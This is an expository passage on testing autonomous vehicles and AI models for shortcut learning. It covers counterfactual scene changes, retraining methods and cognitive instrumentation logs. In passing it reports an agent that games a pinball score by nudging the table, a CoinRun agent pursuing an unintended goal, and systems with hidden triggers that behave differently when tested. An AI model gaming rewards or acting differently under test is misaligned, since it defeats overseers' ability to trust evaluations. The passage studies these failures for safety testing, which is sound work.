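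ResNet-50 is now an old network, and later researchers have studied the same question in language models and in models that combine images with text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two networks of the same design to translate questions into database queries, one of them without the schema, which lists the database's tables and fields. They argue that accuracy can't reliably distinguish memorisation from generalisation in such networks, and they propose pass/fail scores based partly on the network's internal mechanism. Because this is a position paper with one demonstration, its evidence for the problem is stronger than its evidence for the remedy.

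### Same answer, different internals

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the limit more strongly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks. They write that test performance predicts performance in use only if the model has the desired internal mechanism, and that behavioural evaluation, which looks only at outputs, cannot determine whether it does. For this they cite *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), which Barez also co-wrote.

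Wani and colleagues measured something narrower than that sentence suggests. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They shifted, cropped, scaled or rotated each image, or laid text over it, without changing the correct answer. They then recorded whether the model's answer changed and how much its internal representation of the input changed. The representation is a long list of numbers, which they read from the last layer of the network.

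Wani and colleagues' main results come from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, on four samples of 3,500 images. For 37.6% of images, at least one alteration changed the answer. Text that suggested an answer changed the most answers, 19.2%, compared with 6.4% for random characters in the same position. The new part of the work is measuring the model's internal state as well. When the model wrote its answer freely, the added text moved its internal representation by an average of 78% of the distance between two unrelated images, while shifting the image moved it by only 4%. In many cases the answer stayed the same even though the representation had moved. They call such an answer merely fortuitous, as opposed to one where the internal state is also stable.

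The 78% partly reflects changes in wording, since a freely written answer can be rephrased without changing its content. The paper therefore bases its conclusions mainly on other readings, including some taken before the model starts to answer. Text overlays caused the largest movement in those readings too. But that movement isn't obviously bad, because a model's internal state would also change if it read the added text, treated it as irrelevant and answered from the picture. Similarly, if a vehicle registers a new billboard behind a pedestrian and still brakes for her, the change in its internal state doesn't show that it braked for the wrong reason.

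Wani and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than mechanistic. It doesn't trace where in the network the movement starts or which computation produced the answer, and it doesn't prove that behaviour cannot identify a mechanism. It is good evidence that a stable answer doesn't imply a stable process. It also gives little reason to hope that larger models will solve the problem on their own. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 2-billion one, at 65.4% against 61.7%, but text overlays changed 27.0% of its answers. They changed 19.6% of the 8-billion version's answers, about the same share as for the 2-billion version.

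The argument about ties supports the general claim more firmly, provided it is worded carefully. Barez and colleagues write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from brittle shortcuts. For vehicles, the danger arises when two of them behave identically on every input *in the test* but differently on other inputs. Two vehicles that behaved identically on every possible input would be equally dangerous to pedestrians, however they computed their answers.

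### When statistics make the reason unnecessary

Given that qualification, one can seriously argue that testers should stop asking for reasons and collect more representative data instead. Suppose a driverless shuttle runs a fixed route around a campus. The operator freezes its software and records 30,000 encounters with pedestrians in ordinary service, with no collisions. By the 3/n rule, the collision rate is below 1 in 10,000 encounters at 95% confidence. The shuttle may be detecting people, or it may be braking for some feature of the route that happens to be present wherever people cross. The bound is the same in either case, as long as the route and software don't change. Engineers reason similarly when they reuse a program because it has run for years without failing.

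This argument is sound when five conditions hold. The recorded encounters must be a fair sample of future ones, including those in bad weather and late in the evening, and they must be close to independent. The software and the route must stay the same, and the operator must notice every failure. There must also be enough encounters to support the failure rate the operator wants to claim, which is realistic for bumps and scrapes but much harder for deaths. A slow shuttle on a closed site may come close to meeting these conditions, but ten runs on a test track do not, however many pedestrians the vehicle avoids.

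*Position* (2026), a paper on what regulators now ask of AI developers, argues that even continuous monitoring of behaviour cannot bound a system's latent properties, such as a hidden tendency that has not yet shown itself. That is right, so a failure count can't establish that a system contains no hidden trigger. It can still support the claim that the shuttle hits fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians on its route, as long as the conditions that would set off a trigger are as common in the sample as they will be later. A system that recognises tests and behaves differently in them breaks that condition, and a later section deals with such systems.

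Updates are the most routine problem. As Barez and colleagues note, once a model changes after its evaluation, the results describe an earlier version, not the one running. If Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 vehicles received new driving software every month, each version would cover about 1.8 million miles. Without failures, those miles would be enough to show that the rate of reported crashes is no higher than the human rate. They would not be enough for the injury rate, and they would be less than a hundredth of what the death rate requires. To add the months together, the developer has to argue that the updates didn't affect whatever made the earlier miles safe, so the safety case again depends on why the system succeeded. The developer can't assume this, because D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies show that even a small change can produce a network that behaves differently under stress.

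A system can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often in rare cases. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians on the campus route uses a wheelchair. The operator's 30,000 encounters then include about three wheelchair users. Three passes only bound the failure rate for that group at 63%, even though the overall bound of 1 in 10,000 is correct. The operator could collect more encounters with wheelchair users, but it first has to identify them as a group to test, along with any other group whose failures the average might hide.

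If the operator moves the shuttle to a town centre, the sampling condition fails, because the 30,000 encounters are no longer a sample of what the shuttle will meet. Even a change that looks minor to people can matter, as the retinal model's unfamiliar camera shows. The operator can start counting again from zero, with real pedestrians in front of the shuttle during the count. Or it can argue that the campus record carries over, but to do that it must find out what made the shuttle stop on campus.

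## Changing the test scene to find what the system responds to

Testers who can't inspect a vehicle's software can still learn what it responds to by changing the scene and watching whether its behaviour changes. A counterfactual test is a pair of runs that differ in one feature. If the vehicle stops for the test dummy when a lamp post's shadow lies across the road, and drives into the dummy when the shadow is gone, it relied at least partly on the shadow.

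### How to run a counterfactual test

The tester first lists the cues that could have produced the passes. Anything that stayed the same in every passing run is a candidate, such as the kerb, the shadow, the dummy's clothing, the time of day, or the rig that pulls the dummy across the road.

Software can also suggest candidates if it has access to the planner. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for driving planners trained to imitate human drivers. Such planners can tie a decision to a roadside object or building facade that happened to be there when the human braked. The audit estimates how strongly the planner depends on each element of the scene and compares this with the element's physical relevance, judged from the time to collision, the element's position relative to the drivable corridor, and the type of object. A facade that strongly influences braking but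 has no physical way to affect the drive is a candidate. The relevance estimate comes from the geometry of the scene, so coincidences in the training data don't affect it.

The tester then changes one cue at a time. She should both remove the cue from scenes where it belongs and add it to scenes where it doesn't, because the two changes reveal different faults.

| Scene | Vehicle that detects her | Vehicle that brakes for the shadow | Vehicle that always brakes at that kerb |
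|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and shadow | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Pedestrian, no shadow | Stops | Usually hits her | Stops |
| Shadow, no pedestrian | Drives on | Stops | Stops |
| Neither | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |

In the two middle rows, the pedestrian cue and the shadow cue point to opposite actions. Empty-road scenes are also useful for testing pedestrian avoidance, because they are the only scenes in this table that reveal the vehicle that always brakes at the kerb.

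Everything except the cue should vary at random from pair to pair and stay the same within a pair. For example, the dummy might walk fast in both runs of one pair and slowly in both runs of the next. A difference in the system's response within a pair then points to the cue, and the variety across pairs guards against a result that holds only for one walking speed. The tester should also randomise which run of each pair comes first. If she does all the runs with the shadow in the morning and all those without it in the afternoon, the height of the sun will differ too.

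Pass or fail is a coarse measure for comparing the two runs. Suppose the vehicle starts to brake 22 metres from the dummy with the shadow and 15 metres from it without. At the speed used earlier, it needs 14 metres to stop, so it passes both times. But the shadow accounts for seven of the eight metres of margin in the first run, and on a wet road the run without it might end in a collision.

### What four changed runs add

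After ten identical passes, the tester in the constructed example gave detection a weight of 0.624, the shadow 0.374 and luck 0.002, and more repetition could not separate the first two. She now removes the shadow for four runs. Assume that a vehicle relying on it passes only 30% of runs without it, perhaps because it occasionally brakes for something else. A vehicle that detects the pedestrian still passes 99%, and a lucky one 60%. If the vehicle passes all four runs, the unscaled weights become:

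- Detection: 0.4522 × 0.99^4 = 0.4344
- Cue: 0.2713 × 0.3^4 = 0.0022
- Luck: 0.0012 × 0.6^4 = 0.0002

Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the last row below.

| Passes without the shadow | Detection | Cue | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.624 | 0.374 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.154 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Each pass without the shadow multiplies the odds that the system is detecting the pedestrian, rather than relying on the shadow, by 0.99/0.3, or 3.3. Four such passes raise those odds from 5:3 to almost 200:1. They also raise the estimated chance that the system will avoid a pedestrian on the street with no lamp post from 62% to 98%.

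One failure would change the result considerably. After three passes and a failure, the probability that the vehicle is detecting the pedestrian would be about 0.46, and the probability that it is responding to the cue would be 0.53, because a vehicle that detects pedestrians 99% of the time should rarely fail. A tester who dismisses the failure as a glitch and repeats the run will reach the wrong conclusion, so she has to decide beforehand which runs she may discard.

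The calculation also covers only the explanations on her list. Suppose the 0.5 she first gave to detection combined two explanations, 0.3 for detecting the pedestrian and 0.2 for detecting the rig that moves the dummy. The rig was on the track in all fourteen runs, including the four without the shadow, so a vehicle that brakes for the rig passes as often as one that brakes for the pedestrian, and the ratio between the two explanations stays at 3 to 2. The 0.995 therefore splits into about 0.597 for the pedestrian and 0.398 for the rig. Streets have no rigs, so the chance of avoiding the next pedestrian drops from 98% to 59%.

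Another pair of tests can check whether the system is responding to the rig. The tester can run the rig across the road without the dummy, or move the dummy by some other means, but she will only do so if she has thought of the rig as a possible cause.

### Shortcuts that changed scenes exposed

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation spurious when it links the right answer to a feature irrelevant to the task. Models exploit these correlations as shortcuts. The survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds usually appearing in front of water, from those that come from how people collected the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

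Which remedy works depends on where the misleading correlation comes from. The test rig appears with pedestrians only on the track, so a developer can break that link by collecting data on streets. But pedestrians do gather at zebra crossings, so even representative street data will reinforce a vehicle's habit of braking for painted stripes. To separate the two cues, the tester has to stage one scene with a pedestrian and no stripes, and another with stripes and no pedestrian.

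Training does little to prevent shortcuts. As the survey explains, a developer usually gives the model images and labels without specifying how to get from one to the other, and models tend to learn whichever predictive feature is easier. They may also learn the shortcut if the relevant feature is noisier. A large model can memorise the few examples where the shortcut fails, and so get a perfect training score without learning the real task.

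The problem is usually called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions in the early twentieth century. Examination showed that Hans was reading his questioners' subtle facial expressions. He couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hiding the face was a counterfactual test in the sense used here, because the horse and the questions stayed the same.

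In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a similar case in image recognition. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 labelled photographs, to compare a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses very accurately, but about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text in a lower corner naming their source. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that contributed to an answer, led the researchers to suspect that the older classifier relied on this text. They tested this by editing pictures. Removing the text greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the text onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

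Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car is more convincing evidence that the system responds to the tag than removing it is. Removing the tag might have damaged the picture in some other way, but damage wouldn't explain why the system labeled a sports car a horse.

The tag edits ruled out one shortcut in the neural network, but they did not test for another that it had learned. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded the edges of the others, and it learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from padding that continued a plain blue sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. The team missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only after software grouped the heatmaps by similarity.

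Zech and colleagues (2018) studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Delzer and Bender (2026) recount in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a network based its predictions on markers specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common among one hospital's patients than another's, so recognising the hospital helped the network guess the diagnosis. Test images from the same hospitals would carry the same markers, so the network would do well on them. Images from a hospital missing from the training data would lack those markers, so they can be used to test whether the network relies on them.

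An agent's goal can go wrong in the same way. Langosco and colleagues (2022) studied agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, still jumping over the obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its developers didn't intend. Skilful driving in an unfamiliar scene is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle is pursuing the right goal.

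In another of Lapuschkin and colleagues' cases, a network played a pinball video game without using the flippers, by nudging the table so that the ball kept crossing a scoring switch. That network did maximise the score, and the fault was in what the score rewarded. CoinRun differs because its reward was for the coin, as intended, but no result from the training levels could show whether the agent had learned to pursue the coin or the end of the level.

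### Recent cases in driving and robotics

These failures are years old, but driving researchers still treat shortcuts as an open problem. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes driving models that learn a link between scene and action without accounting for the background context that affects both. The paper expresses doubt that adding an explanation module to such a model is a viable path, and changes the training instead. Its method builds a version of the do-operator into the network, using a stored dictionary of typical driving contexts. Testers still have to establish whether such training has worked on a given vehicle.

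Some newer driving systems use vision-language models and have achieved better driving scores. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that these scores can't show whether the improvement comes from causal reasoning or from shortcuts that the language introduces. It cites a benchmark, CausalDriveBench, on which models' accuracy at answering causal questions about a scene was uncorrelated with their accuracy at predicting the vehicle's path.

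This problem is easy to test for in robot arms. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), such a model can confuse the task with the particular scene, camera position or movement that accompanied it in training. If a cup on a blue mat always came with the instruction to lift the cup, the model can respond to the mat instead of the words. A tester can check for this by changing only the instruction. If the arm still lifts the cup when told to push it, its earlier successes were not evidence that it follows instructions. According to the same paper, more training data helps only if it adds the relevant variation, so more examples of lifting cups from blue mats would not help.

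*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains robot models to predict features of the future that stay the same when the visual surroundings change. The paper reports that counterfactual tests showed less reliance on shortcuts. On LIBERO-Plus, the paper's test of visual robustness, the method succeeded 69.1% of the time on average, 11.4 percentage points more than the strongest alternative. It still failed in nearly a third of attempts, but the failure rate alone doesn't show how many of those failures came from shortcuts, because an altered view may also make the task harder for a robot that is attending to the right things.

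### Varying what each component responds to

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives testers of opaque components a hypothetical example. A vehicle might appear to recognise stop signs but stop whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, whatever the shape or orientation. It would pass every test that used an ordinary stop sign.

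To find out whether a vehicle responds to a stop sign or only to its red colour, a tester can present one without the other. Driving the vehicle past a red delivery van or a red advertisement is a better test than painting a stop sign blue. Real streets are full of red vans and advertisements, and a vehicle that brakes for each one is likely to be hit from behind, whereas it may never encounter a blue stop sign. To test realistically whether the vehicle recognises a sign that doesn't look red, the tester could use one that has faded in the sun or one under coloured street lighting. Which tests matter depends on the environment stated in the safety case.

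Random variation can also miss the component that has the problem, as with the varied crossing geometry that *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* warns about. Suppose a test team runs a thousand crossings with different speeds, angles and starting points. These changes are a demanding test for the planner, which works with positions and velocities. But the classifier receives images of the same dummy in the same jacket, varying only in size and slightly in angle. If it has learned to recognise the jacket, it will recognise the dummy every time.

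To test the classifier, the tester has to vary the clothing, body shapes, postures, skin tones, lighting and backgrounds in its input. To test the prediction software, she needs people in the scene who hesitate, turn back or start to run. For each of the five claims in the causal chain, she can ask which features of the scene reach the component responsible and whether her test plan varies any of them.

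A Department of Defense guidebook estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios for an autonomous system could easily run to billions or trillions of combinations, too many for a test team to write by hand. It recommends automatic domain randomisation, in which an algorithm generates many versions of a simulated test. The algorithm can vary the surroundings, such as lighting, weather and terrain, and also the vehicle, by adding sensor noise or limiting its actuators.

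Randomisation is good at finding failures but doesn't by itself explain the passes. The testers have to record the settings of every run, check which ones go with failure, and then confirm the suspicion with pairs. The guidebook also warns of bias in the randomisation. If the generator puts dark clothing mostly in night scenes, for example, the testers can't separate the effect of the clothing from that of the darkness. A generator also varies only the parameters it has been given, so if the rig isn't one of them, it will be in every simulated run.

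### Correcting a shortcut once testers find it

A developer whose vehicle turns out to rely on the shadow will want to retrain it. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for retraining image classifiers under difficult conditions. They used five image collections, four of them in two versions, which made nine cases. Each case had one irrelevant cue that correlated with the right answer, such as the opacity of a watermark on pictures of smiling faces. Most cases had only 1,000 images. The smallest groups, in which the cue went with the wrong answer, had eight images for training and two for validation, the check developers use to choose between versions of a model.

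A high validation score can hide a network's reliance on a shortcut. In one study, a network was trained to detect breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals. One hospital's images had a pink cast and the other's a purple one, and the researchers selected the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue had one colour and 98% of the diseased tissue had the other. Before correction, the network scored 99.0% on validation images with the same imbalance, but only 55.3%, barely better than chance, on a test set with equal numbers of every combination of colour and diagnosis.

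The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of cue and correct answer, then over the nine cases. The overall averages are calculated from the study's results.

| Method | What it does | What the developer must have in advance | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | | 64.7% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on a balanced sample | Cue labels for enough images to balance the sample | 68.8% |
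| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on groups where it does badly | Cue labels for all training and validation images | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's component from the network's internal representation | Cue labels for a representative sample | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to the cue | Cue labels for a representative sample | 78.9% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Adds altered images to the training set | A teacher who can judge the altered images | 84.1% |

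Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. It starts from the network's decision and searches for a small, realistic change to the image that would reverse it, whereas the tester on the track picks a cue first and checks whether it changes the decision. A teacher then looks at the altered image. If the program made the watermark bolder and the network now classifies the face as smiling, but the teacher sees the same straight face, the change has exposed a shortcut. The method then adds the image to the training set with its original label, so the network learns that a bold watermark can accompany a straight face.

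The search proposes the changes, so nobody has to name the cue beforehand. That is an advantage, but the comparison favors the method a little, because its teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data. This network stood in for an expert free of the bias, and a developer may not have one. Bender also led the development of the method, so a replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

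The other four methods need someone to label which images contain the cue. For the results in the table, Delzer and Bender gave the methods correct labels. They then tried to produce labels automatically by grouping heatmaps, the technique that had found the aeroplane padding. Grouping failed to give usable labels in four of the nine cases, and in one case where they did use it, only 20% of the labels for a small group were right. Poor labels can make a correction harmful. On images of ovarian follicles, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with automatic ones.

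The best method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, failed on the second version of the cancer images. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The altered images looked plausible, and the researchers didn't have the expertise in tissue pathology to work out what had gone wrong.

These results come from one small network design, with two-way decisions and one deliberate cue per case, so the ranking may not apply to a vehicle. The dependence on prior knowledge will probably be harder to avoid. After correcting the reliance on the shadow, a developer still needs new counterfactual runs with shadows that were not used in the retraining.

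### Where changed scenes mislead

Unlisted cues are the most serious weakness, and researchers find them even in data they prepared themselves. Delzer and Bender used software to group the heatmaps for the cancer images, and it separated images with a black bar across them from those without. The bar was a defect in a few images from one hospital, and by chance it appeared only with healthy tissue. In another collection, where they had made gender the misleading cue for hair colour, the software grouped the images by background colour. Both collections appeared to contain a spurious correlation that the researchers had not intended.

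A tester can reduce this risk by asking people outside the team to suggest cues and by moving the whole test to a different track with a different dummy and rig. If the vehicle then fails, the tester knows her list of cues was incomplete, but not which cues she missed, because everything changed at once.

Edits can also introduce new cues. A network's behaviour is very hard to predict on images unlike its training images, so erasing a pedestrian from a picture may leave a smudge that affects the result more than her absence does. Physical changes have the same problem. To remove the lamp post's shadow, the tester can cover it with a grey sheet, but the sheet is a new object on the road. Waiting for cloud changes the light everywhere, and coming back at another hour only moves the shadow. The tester can check for side effects with a sham edit, such as laying the sheet on a part of the road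 that never had a shadow. If that also changes the vehicle's braking, she can't attribute the earlier result to the shadow.

Changing one cue at a time fails when cues can replace each other. A vehicle might ignore pedestrians and brake if it registers either the shadow or the rig. If a tester removes only one of these cues, the vehicle still brakes for the other. It passes both tests, and a tester who stops there will credit it with detecting pedestrians. The tester would see that it ignores pedestrians only by removing both cues in the same run.

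Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten cues that can each be present or absent give 1,024 scenes. To test cues in pairs, six well-chosen scenes can include all four combinations of any two of the ten cues. A failure in one of the six doesn't identify the responsible pair, so testers need follow-up runs to find it. A vehicle that can rely on any one of three cues may still pass all six scenes, because they don't necessarily include one where all three cues are absent.

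The tester's findings can also go out of date if the vehicle keeps learning in service. The Department of Defense imagines a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. This shortcut would develop after testing, and the change may be barely perceptible.

Finally, the tester cannot see some of the differences between runs. Because perception software can be brittle, two runs that she considers the same except for the shadow may differ in other ways that affect the vehicle's behavior. If the vehicle stops in one run but not the other, the shadow may not be the reason.

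She can measure this instability by running some pairs in which she changes nothing. Suppose the vehicle stops in only one of the two runs in 3 of 20 unchanged pairs. If that happens in 4 of 20 pairs when she removes the shadow from one run, she has learned almost nothing about the shadow. If it happens in 10, she also needs to check which runs failed. Instability alone should make the vehicle fail about as often with the shadow as without it, so there would be only about a 1% chance of nine or more of the ten failures happening without the shadow.

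## Recording what the system perceived and planned

A recorder inside the vehicle can reveal differences between runs that a tester beside the track can't see. If the vehicle stops in one run and hits the dummy in the next, the log may show that the software listed a pedestrian in the first run and nothing in the second. Defence testers use the term "cognitive instrumentation" for recording what a system perceived, how it reasoned and what it planned during a test. Haugh and colleagues put "instrumenting machine thinking" first in their list of ten challenges in testing autonomous systems.

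### What to record, and where

The observability points that Koopman and Wagner proposed are most useful where one part of the software passes a result to the next, because the chain of claims can fail at each handover. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that testers need records of both the sensor outputs that go into perception and the resulting changes in the world model, the database that the vehicle's decisions draw on. A tester who has only the world model can't tell whether the camera was blinded or the software missed a person in a clear image.

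The table follows one invented run. The vehicle is travelling at 14 metres per second, and the dummy steps out 35 metres ahead.

| Observability point | What the recorder keeps | First relevant entry | Distance to the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor output | Camera frames and radar returns, with capture times | 0.05 s | 34.3 m |
| Object list | Position, size and speed of each object | 0.20 s | 32.2 m |
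| Class label | The label and the software's confidence in it | 0.35 s | 30.1 m |
| Predicted paths | Where each object should be over the next few seconds | 0.50 s | 28.0 m |
| Planner output | The chosen path, the rejected paths and their scores | 0.60 s | 26.6 m |
| Brake command | Time and force | 0.70 s | 25.2 m |

At this speed the software must report the object by 21 metres, and it did so with 11 metres to spare. The entries are also in the right order. The tester compares the listed object's position with that of a tracker on the dummy to check that the object was the dummy and not the rig pulling it.

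The prediction comes only 0.1 seconds before the change of plan. If the clocks on two of the vehicle's computers differ by 0.2 seconds, the log can reverse that order, or make a plan that changed before the prediction appear to have changed after it. A safer method is to number every message and have each plan store the numbers of the object list and prediction it used. The recorder should also save the time the camera captured each frame. An object list issued at 0.20 seconds from a frame captured at 0.05 seconds describes the scene when the vehicle was 2.1 metres further back.

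The tester must also decide beforehand what counts as a track, a record that follows one object from frame to frame. If a single momentary "pedestrian" detection is enough, almost any run will contain a pedestrian track. She might require the object to appear in three successive object lists.

Comparing the log with the truth can be difficult even with good clocks. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a machine's world model is typically nothing like a person's, and that the information most useful to the machine may not be what a human would want for the same job. A planner might use a grid of cells that the vehicle must not enter, with no entry called "pedestrian". Somebody then has to translate the grid before checking it, and a translation error will look like a perception error.

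### Five ways to hit a tree

Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, uses the example of a vehicle that hits a tree to explain why testers need this data, and gives five possible causes of the crash. For each cause, the table adds what a good log might contain and where an engineer would look for a repair.

| Cause | What the log might contain | Where to look for a repair |
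|---|---|---|
| It failed to see the tree | No object at the tree's position | Sensors or detection software |
| It failed to recognise the tree | An object there, labelled "tall grass" | Classifier or training data |
| It didn't know that trees are impassable | The label "tree" on ground marked as drivable | Rules about what the vehicle can cross |
| It failed to plan a path around the tree | An impassable tree and a path that goes through it | Planner |
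| It chose to hit the tree | A clear path with a worse score, because a person stood in it | Possibly nowhere |

From outside, all five look like a vehicle hitting a tree. The last may have been the best decision available, but the tester can tell only if the recorder kept the paths the planner rejected.

Some faults occur even though every entry in the log is true. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish an incorrect world model, which contradicts the facts, from an incomplete one, which lacks information the decision needs. Their example is a vehicle that decides how to brake using only feedback from its drive wheels. On ice, it might do significantly better if it also had data on the temperature, the recent weather or the road material. A tester who only checks whether the entries are true will miss this kind of fault, so she also has to ask what information the decision required.

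They also discuss the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian at night in 2018. Writing before the investigation had finished, they offered several explanations, which they called purely speculative. The software might have classified her as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or located her in the wrong place. It might have predicted that she would be clear of the road in time. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly but left the response to the human driver because so many of its alarms were false. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

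### Forty passes, six of them unexplained

The same diagnosis works on a success. In a hypothetical series of tests, a tester runs 40 crossings, varying the light, clothing and walking speed, and the vehicle avoids the dummy every time. She then checks each log for a pedestrian track before the vehicle changed course. She finds one in 34 runs, but in the other six the vehicle changed course before a pedestrian track appeared.

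| Question | Result | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the vehicle avoid the dummy? | 40/40 | 100% | 91.2% to 100% |
| Did it track a pedestrian before changing course? | 34/40 | 85% | 70.2% to 94.3% |

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For 34 out of 40, the lower end is the rate at which 34 or more would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which 34 or fewer would. With no failures, the upper end is 100% and the lower end is 0.025^(1/40), or 91.2%. The earlier table of unbroken passes put the whole 5% on one side, so its bounds are slightly tighter. Both intervals assume the runs are independent.

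The vehicle avoided the dummy in all forty runs, but if the safety case is that it will avoid people on streets because it detects them, six of those passes don't support it. Suppose that detection works as often on the street as on the track, that it caused the other 34 passes, and that whatever prevented a collision in the six is absent on the street. The vehicle would then avoid about 85% of pedestrians, and the data would not rule out a figure as low as about 70%.

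If the developer called the six runs invalid and reported 34 out of 34, the lower bound would rise from 70.2% to 89.7%, but only because the report would leave out the runs that count against the claim.

The six runs aren't necessarily lucky, though. The recorder may have dropped some messages, which would leave a gap in their numbering. The software may have tracked the dummy as an "unknown object" and given it room, which is an acceptable reason if the developer adds it to the safety case and tests it on new runs. A second sensor may have triggered the response, or the vehicle may have been slowing for a parked van. If none of these explains a run, a shadow or a random path becomes a more plausible explanation. The tester can set aside a run with a recording fault, provided she applies the same rule to the other 34.

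She should also check what the six have in common. Suppose ten of the forty runs took place in low sun, and all six are among them. If the missing tracks had nothing to do with the sun, the chance of all six falling in those ten runs would be about 1 in 18,000. She may have looked at twenty conditions before finding this one, which makes a coincidence more likely, but still unlikely enough to justify a new set of runs in low sun.

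In the other 34 runs the track came first, but that order alone doesn't prove that detection caused the pass.

### Licensing a system on its reasons

The Institute for Defense Analyses had already proposed a way to use this kind of evidence in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016). The paper recommends that an authority license a system for specified missions in specified conditions, much as a driving licence covers cars but not buses. In its example, a reconnaissance drone that has trouble in high winds might first get a licence for flat terrain in light wind, then one for stronger wind or for obstacles but not both, and eventually one for general use.

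Each licence rests on arguments like those in a safety case, and much of the evidence comes from what Tate and colleagues call normative oracles. A normative oracle consists of a standard for good behaviour, a method for comparing the system with that standard, and a way to score the result. The comparison can cover the system's internals, so an oracle for the pedestrian test could examine the object list as well as the gap. Tate and colleagues note that even a minor departure from the standard can be valuable for diagnosis when the system has passed overall, as it did in the six runs.

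Tate, summarizing the proposal in 2019, wrote that such measurements could let certifiers trust a system in untested situations because it is "consistently acting for the right reasons". Consistent detection by day doesn't show that the vehicle will detect people at night, but recording the detections lets testers check detection separately. The developer can replay recordings of night streets through the perception software and count the people it misses, without driving a vehicle toward anyone.

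The oracle has to stay independent of the system it checks. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. Developers took a check for misaligned data packets and built it into the routine that handled them. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took. Something similar could happen if a vehicle's developer built the tester's rule into the planner, so that it waited for a pedestrian track before changing course. The six unexplained runs would disappear from the log, and the tester would need a new check to find out whether the vehicle now reacted too late.

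Tate says that licensing of this kind would also require abandoning the distinctions between engineering, developmental testing, operational testing, acceptance and later reassessment, which he expects to be a major cultural and organisational challenge for defence acquisition. A change in requirements would mean both altering the system and renewing its licence. According to the 2016 paper, much work remains on how to organise the evidence into successful arguments, so the paper is better read as a research programme than as a procedure ready for use.

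### What the Department of Defense recommends

In its September 2025 guidebook, the US Department of Defense still calls cognitive instrumentation an emerging solution. It recommends building the recording tools into the system and using them in operation as well as in testing. It advises testers to log sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings and its decision pathways. It also advises them to develop displays that highlight uncertainty and possible bias, and to change the test environment to see how the system responds.

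The department lists four drawbacks. The method makes testing more complex and requires specialised tools and expertise. Designing the internal framework for it can be expensive. The volume of data may overwhelm the testers. Particularly for AI components, the recordings may not make the system understandable, so testers may also need explainable-AI tools or other evaluations.

One uncompressed camera that produces 30 two-megapixel colour frames a second generates 180 megabytes a second, so eight of them fill more than 5 terabytes in an hour. Object lists take up far less space, but if the developer keeps only the lists, the tester cannot check what the software failed to list. On a test track, keeping the frames for a few seconds on either side of each crossing is a reasonable compromise.

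Sparrow and colleagues warn that limits on space, weight and power will sometimes restrict the instruments. Recording can also slow the vehicle's computers, so testers should repeat some runs with the recorder off and compare braking distances.

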